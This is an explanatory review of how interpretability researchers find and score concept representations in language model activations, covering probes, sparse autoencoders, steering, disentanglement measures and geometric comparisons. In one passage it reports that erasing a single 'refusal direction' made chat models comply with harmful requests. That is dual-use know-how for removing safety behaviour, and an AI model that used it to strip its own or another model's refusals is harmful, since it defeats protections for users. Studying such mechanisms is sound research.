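# Scoring concept representations found in language model activations without assuming their shape

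## Concept representations and what a score of them should measure

A concept representation is a geometric object inside a language model, such as a direction or a flat region, that researchers take to carry a nameable concept like refusal, animals or days of the week. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has produced many procedures for finding such objects but far fewer ways to tell whether a procedure found the right one. No one has a list of a model's concepts and their shapes to check against, so a score has to rest on indirect evidence. Researchers can check how well the object predicts the concept or fits the data, what the model writes when they move its internal state onto the object, and what remains of the concept after they remove the object.

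### Activations and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector for each token, usually a thousand or more numbers long, called the token's activation. Most of the work described here uses the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, indexes activations by layer, model component and token position. A shape that researchers find at one of these locations may not exist at another.

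Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it writes. The common method adds a vector *s* to the activation *h* with some strength α, giving h′ = h + αs. Another method moves the activation part of the way towards a chosen point *s*, giving h′ = (1 − α)h + αs. This second method works only for concept representations whose shape supplies such a point, while the first needs only a direction.

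*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request or complies. Erasing that direction made models comply with harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) slightly complicates this result. It computes a separate direction for each of eleven sets of refusals and finds that the directions differ, with those for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing capabilities. However, steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often.

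The concept of animals has subcategories (mammals, birds, reptiles), each with many members, which makes it a multinomial concept, meaning one with many values instead of two. A position along one direction is a single number, so it can only put lion, sparrow and beaver in an order, and animals have no order. Pushing activations along that direction may well still make the model write about animals.

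### The candidate shapes

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, so that it was a point in a room with the origin in the middle of the floor.

A direction is a vector, such as v = (1, 0, 0). The activation h = (3, 1, 4) gets the score v · h = 3, and steering it two units along v gives (5, 1, 4). The other two coordinates don't affect the score, and steering leaves them unchanged.

A linear subspace consists of all linear combinations of a set of directions. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give the plane of all points (q₁, q₂, 0). Every linear subspace contains the origin, because all the coefficients can be zero.

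An affine subspace drops that last requirement. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, the paper behind the benchmark MAxBench, write it as

A = { Lq + b | q ∈ ℝᵏ }

where L is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, q holds the coefficients and b is the offset. With the two floor arrows as L and b = (0, 0, 5), the result is a ceiling five units up, and q = (2, −1) picks out the point (2, −1, 5). *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* describes such regions as multidimensional generalisations of directions, and a direction is indeed the case k = 1, b = 0. The offset does more than lift the plane. Any point on the ceiling would serve as b if only the plane mattered, since L reaches all the others. But MAxBench samples points around b, so the choice of b also settles which part of the ceiling the samples come from.

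A collection of directions is a list of vectors, such as (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which need not be perpendicular. Only a few are active on any one token. Combinations of these three fill all of three-dimensional space, so their span is uninformative and the specific vectors on the list are what matter.

A mixture of Gaussians is a set of clouds. Mammals might form one cloud centered at (4, 0, 5) and stretched along the first coordinate, and birds another centered at (0, 4, 5) and stretched along the second. The clouds have soft edges, so a point is more or less likely under the mixture rather than strictly inside or outside it.

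A manifold here means a curved line or surface. For example, the days of the week could lie on the circle (cos θ, sin θ, 5), with Monday at θ = 0, Tuesday at θ = 2π/7 and so on. The ceiling from before contains both this circle and its centre, (0, 0, 5), which is the average of the seven days and equally far from all of them. Someone who recovers a flat shape from these points and uses their mean as the offset has therefore centred the shape on a point that doesn't correspond to any day.

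### How the recovery methods arrive at a shape

Difference in means is the simplest method. For a yes-or-no concept, it subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. For a multinomial concept, Appapogu and colleagues take the difference between the average activations for each pair of values (lion minus sparrow, lion minus beaver and so on) and stack these differences in a matrix. They use the matrix's leading singular vectors as L. These vectors are the few perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences.

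In the probe-weights method, researchers train a linear classifier to predict the concept's value from the activation, then take the leading singular vectors of the classifier's weight matrix as L.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels for the individual values and keeps the directions along which the concept's activations vary most. Factor analysis is similar but also models noise. It assumes x = Wz + ε, where z holds a few hidden factors and ε is noise that is independent across coordinates, so the covariance of the data is WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. PCA can favor a coordinate just because it is noisy, while factor analysis can absorb that noise into Ψ. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, point out that rotating the factors leaves the covariance unchanged, so factor analysis identifies a subspace but no particular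 axes within it. For all the flat shapes so far, MAxBench uses the mean activation of the concept's examples as the offset.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from general text and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then pick the dictionary entries, or features, whose activity best tracks the concept.

A mixture of factor analysers also learns from general text. It divides activation space into regions and fits a small factor analysis in each, x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε, where μₖ is the centre of region k. Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations, with up to 32,000 regions of ten factors each, and found that a broad concept such as emotions tends to spread over several neighbouring regions. Appapogu and colleagues keep only the region most associated with the concept, so their scores for this method may apply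 to a smaller object than its inventors intended.

Spline fitting averages the activations for each value of a concept and runs a smooth curve through the averages in order. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) does this for the days of the week with a periodic cubic spline, which joins cubic pieces into a closed curve that passes exactly through the seven averages. The curve between two averages is interpolated, so actual activations may never fall there. The method also needs ordered values, so MAxBench does not apply it to animals.

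Each of these methods returns its own kind of shape whatever the data look like. PCA, for example, returns a flat region whether the data are a circle, two separate clusters or pure noise. Wehner and colleagues point out more generally that any recovered object builds in assumptions about the concept's geometry and location.

### Why the shape is an open question

Researchers have usually assumed that concepts are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of this idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. By December 2025, the survey had counted 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year. A substantial fraction assume the hypothesis to justify linear probes,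 SAEs or steering vectors, without testing it.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak form is that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several: numbers along a spiral, token positions in a recurrent network arranged like the layers of an onion, and days and months on circles. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, but it doesn't help much with a new concept, because a direction for film-review sentiment is no evidence of a direction for animals. The wording of a concept can also affect how well linear probes detect it. The survey describes an experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

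Later work keeps returning to the days of the week as a counterexample to the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar SAE dictionary entries in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In one group, the seven days lay on a circle in calendar order. They reject only that claim, which is half of the linear representation hypothesis as they understand it. They accept the other half, that an activation is a sum of a few representations. They still call the circle linear in the looser sense that it lies in a plane, which is why their title says "one-dimensionally".

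They also tested whether models use the circle. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers trained a linear probe from the activation to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then replaced that point with another day's and the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so finding a clear shape in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model can compute with it.

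The circle may not be the true shape. Engels and colleagues themselves noticed that the days sit in seven clusters with nothing in between. They then found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday and phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When they pushed the activation around the ring at layer 2, the model's output changed in steps from one day to the next rather than gradually.

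They conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to form a circle. Part of their case assumes that regions where small pushes have little effect are the regions a model normally uses, and they concede that this needs more work. The time-of-day results do not depend on that assumption and seem harder to explain away, whichever side a reader takes.

*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The time-of-day results do not depend on that assumption, which makes them the harder ones to explain away.")*

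Even for the days of the week, the best-studied multinomial concept, the representation could be a plane, a loop or seven clusters. A score that assumed a loop would reward a spline for covering the stretches between the days, which may not represent anything in the model.

### Two demands and their several meanings

A usable score needs criteria that apply to a representation of any shape, whether a plane or a loop. Appapogu and colleagues give two: exclusivity, which requires that a representation contain only the target concept, and completeness, which requires that it capture the whole concept. They compare these to precision and recall. For a search engine, precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant pages that the search returns.

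Other researchers use much the same terms but test for them differently. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) steer one concept at a time in sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They call a feature selective if the other concepts do not change. They also use an older measure, completeness, which is high when a single feature predicts the concept.

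| Demand | Meaning | How researchers check it | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this concept | Every sampled point yields the concept | Steer with points from the shape and judge each text | Exclusivity, as Appapogu and colleagues score it |
| Only this concept | No other concept changes | Steer one concept and measure the others | Selectivity, as in Mueller and colleagues |
| All of it | Every value appears | Measure how widely the steered texts range | Completeness in MAxBench, or coverage |
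| All of it | Nothing is left outside | Remove the shape and train a new classifier on the rest | Completeness by removal |
| All of it | One feature holds the concept | Measure how many features share the prediction | Completeness in Mueller and colleagues |

A representation can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. If every point in a cloud makes the model write about dogs, every sample yields an animal, but the cloud covers almost none of the concept of animals. A region whose points yield animals of every kind but also put each sentence in the past tense passes MAxBench's test of exclusivity and fails on selectivity. Seven SAE features, one for each day of the week, might together capture the whole concept, though no single feature does. Because the whole of activation space also contains the entire concept, a test of completeness is useful only alongside some test of exclusivity.

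MAxBench's definition and score fall in different rows of the table. Its informal definition requires that directions perpendicular to the shape hold no further information about the concept, which is the "nothing left outside" meaning. Its score measures the range of the steered text. A shape could lead the model to name every animal in the dataset while a second copy of the information sat elsewhere in the activation, and the score would not detect that copy.

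A 2023 post on an online forum for AI alignment research proposed judging a direction by classification, steering and removal together. The researchers used Llama-2-7b-chat and pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant event than the other. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, separated the pairs best, with about 83% accuracy against roughly 60% for random directions. In later layers, its direction steered significantly worse than the others. After the researchers removed that direction, a new classifier trained on what remained did as well as if they had removed nothing. Of the simple methods they tried, only difference in means and one other did well at removal.

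## Scoring with linear probes and correlations

Classification is one of the simplest and most widely used ways to find a concept, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. It needs only labelled activations. A high score shows that a separate classifier can detect the concept from the activations, but not that the model uses the information the classifier relies on.

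### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers run a model on labelled text, record its activations at one layer and set some of them aside. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. The probe answers yes when s is above zero. For a multinomial concept, researchers train either one such probe per value or a single probe with one output per value. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

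Held-out accuracy is the share of a probe's predictions that are correct on the activations the researchers set aside. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of sentences contain no animal, a probe that always predicts "no animal" is 95% accurate.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem and doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. The curve plots the share of positive examples that the probe catches against the share of negative examples that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two animal sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other sentences score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an animal sentence with one of the others, and the animal sentence scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

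Both scores for a linear probe depend on linear readability, meaning that a flat boundary separates the examples. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven linear probes, one for each day, could all be perfect. But no straight line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days, so a linear probe for "Monday or Thursday" must make mistakes in that plane, even though the position on the circle determines the answer. Lee and colleagues describe a real case in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

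Linear probes could score perfectly on each of the seven days whether the representations form a continuous loop or seven separate clusters, so probe accuracy can't settle the dispute over the shape of the days of the week.

### Probes that memorise

A probe with enough parameters can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to detect this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, so "run" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

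Hewitt and Liang then trained the same kind of probe on the real task and the control task, and subtracted the control-task accuracy from the real-task accuracy. They call the difference selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of an intervention, so "control-task gap" is a less confusing name.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since the network can memorise even random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 widened the gap to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

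Comparing layers by this gap can also give a different ranking than comparing them by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its control-task gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe on either task.

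*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

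Concepts such as animals are harder to assess with a control task because their true labels also depend almost entirely on the word. "Sparrow", for example, nearly always refers to an animal. Testing the probe on animals that were absent from its training data is more informative for these concepts.

Memorisation matters less for a difference-in-means direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that when such a direction comes from a separate dataset, it cannot have been fitted to the examples it classifies. The paper therefore adds random directions as a control alongside random labels. It measures each result against the spread of its control's scores, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

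### Matching single features to concepts

Researchers train a probe for a concept they have already chosen, but an SAE returns thousands of unlabelled features. The mean correlation coefficient measures how well single features track known concepts. Mueller and colleagues first use the training sentences to find, for each concept zⱼ, the feature whose activity correlates most strongly with it, whether positively or negatively. They then average the correlations of these features on separate test sentences:

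f̂ⱼ = the feature fᵢ with the largest |ρ_train(fᵢ, zⱼ)|

mean correlation coefficient = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ_test(f̂ⱼ, zⱼ)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation and n is the number of concepts. The values of a multinomial concept have no natural numerical encoding, so Mueller and colleagues turn each value into a yes-or-no label, such as "science or not". They average the correlations first over each concept's values and then over the concepts.

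High correlation is a stricter requirement than accurate classification, and the correlation depends on the shape of the representation. On an ideal ring of seven equally frequent days, the direction that points at Monday separates Monday from the other days perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Its correlation with the label "Monday" is only 1/√3, or about 0.58, because the other six days are spread out along that direction instead of sharing one position. This is the highest correlation that any direction in the plane can reach, so a method could recover the ring exactly and still get a mediocre score.

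### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

A low mean correlation coefficient can mean either that the best feature responds to several concepts or that the concept is spread over several features. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) extended an older set of measures that separates these cases. Researchers train a probe to predict K concepts from L features and record in a table R how much each feature contributes to each prediction. The contributions to each concept sum to 1.

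Disentanglement is high when a feature helps to predict only one concept. To compute it for feature i, divide the feature's contributions by their total, so that the resulting shares Pᵢⱼ sum to 1, and then take

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares. The logarithm has base K, the number of concepts, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a feature contributes 0.45 to predicting one of two concepts and 0.05 to predicting the other. The total is 0.5, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, and the disentanglement is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53. A feature with equal shares has an entropy of 1 and a disentanglement of 0. The overall score is the average disentanglement across features, weighted by each feature's total contribution.

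The score depends on the number of concepts, K, because K is the base of the logarithm. If the researchers add two concepts that the feature doesn't help to predict, K becomes 4, the entropy halves and the same feature scores 0.77. Disentanglement scores from studies with different numbers of concepts therefore aren't directly comparable. Mueller and colleagues omit the base and the division by the total from the formula in their main text and give them only in the appendix.

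Completeness, in the DCI-ES sense, is high when a concept needs only one feature:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

The contributions to a concept already sum to 1, so they need no further division, and the base is now L, the number of features. The score is 1 if only one feature contributes and 0 if all features contribute equally.

Informativeness is one minus the probe's prediction error, for which Mueller and colleagues use plain accuracy. Explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. Researchers train probes of increasing capacity κ, such as forests of ever deeper decision trees, and plot the test loss ℓ against capacity. Then

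E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

where A is the area between this curve and the lowest loss that the features allow, ℓ_base is the loss of a trivial predictor and ℓ_best is the lowest loss possible. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any. It is 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows.

Disentanglement and completeness depend on the choice of axes. In an example from Eastwood and colleagues, each feature mixes all the concepts equally, so disentanglement is 0 even though a linear probe can recover every concept perfectly. This score is reasonable for an SAE, because researchers want each of its features to have its own meaning. But rotating the basis of a flat subspace can change both scores without changing the subspace, so they are a poor measure of whether a method found the right one.

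### A test on sentences with known concepts

Mueller and colleagues applied these measures to text in which they knew every concept. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar with random choices, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations.

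They also made positive sentiment more common in the science sentences of the training data, in steps up to a perfect correlation. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a feature that mixed science with positive sentiment could score well on the training sentences but not on the test sentences.

Linear probes had the highest mean correlation coefficients, mostly by a wide margin, until the training correlation reached 0.9. Their scores dropped sharply from there. The probes had the advantage of learning from the labels, which the SAEs did not. But the researchers had checked that probes for single values were nearly perfect on their own value and at chance on other concepts, so the SAEs' lower scores can't be due to the concepts being unreadable by any linear method.

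Among the SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders did best or close to best, and their scores held steady even at a perfect correlation. They learn from the difference between two sentences' activations instead of from single activations. However, Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer of each model and the other SAEs on the middle layer, which they acknowledge makes the comparison harder to interpret. Other researchers' public SAEs, trained on ordinary text, did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences. A second experiment, which tied the past tense to the passive voice, gave largely the same results.

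Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every kind of SAE, but completeness was low. A typical feature predicted only one concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept from all the features. However, the information about each concept was spread over many features. To find out how many, the researchers trained probes that could use only k features. Performance levelled off at about 10 features per concept for most kinds of SAE, but for the ReLU SAE, the simplest kind, it had not levelled off even at 50.

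The concepts may be spread over more than ten features. A concept that depends equally on 10 out of 16,000 features would have a DCI-ES completeness of 0.76, so a low score suggests that many more features each contribute a little. The sentences are also far more uniform than ordinary text, and none of the concepts has more than four values. A concept like animals could well need more features.

Steering a feature often changed other concepts as well as its own, although Mueller and colleagues had expected the high disentanglement to prevent this.

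### When the scores themselves fail

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the measures rather than the methods. They built artificial features directly from known factors, which stand in for concepts, instead of training SAEs, so they knew in advance what a good measure should show.

In one experiment, every feature was a mixture of several factors, so the mean correlation coefficient should have stayed well below 1. As the factors became more correlated, the coefficient rose as high as 0.97, because a feature that tracks one factor then tracks the others too. Disentanglement was too low instead, falling almost to zero, which made these mixtures hard to tell from features that carry no information. Mueller and colleagues avoided the inflated correlations by testing on sentences with uncorrelated concepts, but concepts in ordinary text are usually correlated,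 as when sentences about fish tend to mention water.

The ring problem also appears in these experiments. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor as two features, a sine and a cosine, which together determine it exactly. The mean correlation coefficient was only about 0.85 because it matches each factor with one feature. When they spread each factor over ten features, the coefficient fell to about 0.65, although the factor was still fully recoverable. Disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

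Disentanglement scores can also be too high when there are many more features than concepts, as in any SAE. For linear mixtures, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten. This is a reason for caution about the high scores that Mueller and colleagues found, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because the models' original activations also have far more coordinates than there are concepts and did not score high.

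Small samples cause another kind of error. Among enough random features, one will correlate with the concept by luck. With m features and n samples, Joshi and colleagues show that the mean correlation coefficient of pure noise grows roughly as

√(2 ln m / n)

For 4,096 features and 200 sentences, this is about 0.29. In one of their simulations with half as many features as samples, noise scored 0.83. They advise against trusting the measure when m/n is above 0.1 and recommend always reporting the score of random features for comparison. Mueller and colleagues included a randomly initialised SAE for this comparison. They also chose each feature on one set of sentences and scored it on another, where a feature that did well by chance on the first set has no advantage.

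Joshi and colleagues found no measure that was reliable in every setting. For correlated factors they prefer R², the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe can explain. Their analysis doesn't cover discrete factors, so its exact figures may not apply to concepts such as sentiment or animals.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Even a correct readability score doesn't show whether the model uses the information. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that in the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds with some accuracy, but those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in the activations.

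Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such a gap inside a probe for true and false statements. They broke the probe down into SAE features and ranked these both by their alignment with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. When they switched off different groups of features, they found that those most closely aligned with the probe weren't necessarily the ones the model used.

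Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They use the logit lens, which projects a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary, to list the 20 tokens the feature favours most. They also find the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, and the input score is the share of these that are on the list.

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the token from the list that now ranks highest as the next word. With r for the token's rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

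P = (1 − r/|V|) p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

Of 2,600 features sampled from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. One early feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

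When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of this gain comes from using the same list of tokens to define both the filter and the measure of success.

On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that uses a different measure of success, Arad and colleagues claim that their filtered features improve two- to threefold on the benchmark's published scores. The filter itself evidently contributes a smaller improvement. Compared with their own run without a filter, it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (about 1.2).

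The mean correlation coefficient picks the feature that best detects a concept in the text a model reads, which may be the wrong feature for making the model write about that concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest correlation scores gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to use how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is in the SAE's dictionary to predict how much amplification the feature needs. This worked moderately well, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.82. On Qwen3-8B, it predicted whether a feature would steer at all, but not which of the features that steered needed more amplification.

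## Scoring by geometric fit

Geometric measures compare a recovered shape with the activations it came from, with another recovered shape, or with a shape researchers expect to find, such as a circle. They need no classifier, and most take only a few lines of linear algebra. However, each relies on an assumption about which distances and angles in activation space affect the model's computation.

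### Variance explained and effective rank

Variance explained is the share of the spread in a set of activations that a shape accounts for. Researchers replace each activation x with the nearest point on the shape, x̂, and compute

R² = 1 − Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 if every activation lies exactly on the shape. For a flat region from PCA, it equals the variance along the chosen directions divided by the total variance. If the activations have variances of 6, 3 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, the plane of the first two explains 90%.

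A high score is informative only if the concept causes most of the variation. In a set of sentences about animals, the topic of the sentence may affect the activation more than the animal does, and a plane that captured topics would then score well as a representation of animals. Averaging the activations for each animal first removes much of the unrelated variation, but it also hides how much individual sentences differ from the average. The score also favours larger shapes, because a plane explains at least as much of the variation as any circle in it, and the full activation space explains all of it.

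Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations spread over. One version, the participation ratio, takes the variances λ along the principal directions and computes

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

One version of effective rank divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares. For variances of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 100/46, or about 2.2. Another version, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, gives 2.5 for the same data, so the number is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the version. Both versions count the dimensions of the flat space containing a shape rather than those of the shape itself. For example, weekdays evenly spaced around a ring have an effective rank of 2, although a single angle gives each day's position. The number of values also limits the effective rank, since the averages for seven days can span at most six dimensions.

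### Angles between directions and subspaces

Cosine similarity takes two directions and returns the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A low value can still be far from chance, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, as Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shape of Beliefs*. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, but it is about nine standard deviations above zero.

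Researchers compare two subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. If the columns of L_A and L_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of L_AᵀL_B.

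Suppose one recovery method returns the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another returns the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot products between the two pairs of vectors form a matrix with 1 and 0.6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These diagonal entries are the cosines of the principal angles, so the angles are 0 and 53 degrees. Averaging the squared cosines gives an overlap of (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones.

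Two planes through the origin always share a line in three dimensions, so the angle of 0 degrees is not evidence that the methods agree. A shared line would be remarkable in 4,096 dimensions, where the expected overlap of two random planes is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

Principal angles don't depend on how the activations are distributed. If the activations in the second plane have a variance of 9 along the shared direction and 1 along the other, the first plane explains (9 + 0.36)/10, or 94%, of their variance. If the variances are swapped, it explains (1 + 3.24)/10, or 42%, although the angles are the same. Principal angles also don't depend on the offset of an affine subspace, so a floor and the ceiling above it have principal angles of zero even though they share no points.

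### The causal inner product

Cosines and principal angles rely on the ordinary dot product, but a model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between its concept directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this from the model's last step, in which the probability of the next token y after the text x is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

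Here λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding, the vector the model uses to score that token. Suppose two concepts have the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) among the unembeddings. If we multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every final activation by 3, all the dot products λ · γ stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the concept directions are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8 and an angle of 37 degrees.

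Park, Choe and Veitch therefore define a causal inner product as one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, as with a word's language and its grammatical number. Their concrete version is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. If C was the identity matrix before the stretching, it has 9 and 1 on its diagonal afterwards. The inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is then 9/9 − 1 = 0, so the two concepts are perpendicular again.

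This definition describes a concept through pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025) object in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truthfulness has no such pair, and that "king" and "queen" could equally stand for male and female, words starting with k and words starting with q, or neighbouring playing cards. The derivation also covers only the last layer, but many of the shapes researchers study come from earlier layers.

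Nguyen and Leng's own method, SAND, drops the token pairs. It takes pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one, and subtracts their activations to get differences δᵢ. The concept direction is then proportional to

Σ δᵢ / ‖Ψδᵢ‖

where Ψ is either the identity matrix or the square root of C. The derivation assumes that the rescaled differences scatter evenly around one mean direction. In the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA-2, Nguyen and Leng found that both choices of Ψ gave very similar directions. That agreement is weak evidence about angles, because Ψ only changes how much weight each difference gets in the sum. They also found that the singular values of the centred embedding matrix behind C lay in a narrow range. This is better evidence, since it means that the correction would change most angles in these models only modestly.

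### Whether a feature splits into simpler ones

A two-dimensional representation may be two unrelated one-dimensional features that a method has combined. Engels and colleagues, who found the circle of weekdays, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They test for each case separately.

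For independence, they rotate the plane to every angle θ, measure the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much one reveals about the other), and keep the lowest value:

S = min over θ of I(a_θ ; b_θ)

If S is close to zero, the feature splits into independent parts. On a circle, S stays high because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values.

For parts that are never active together, they look for the narrow strip that contains the largest share of the points:

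M = max over v, c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

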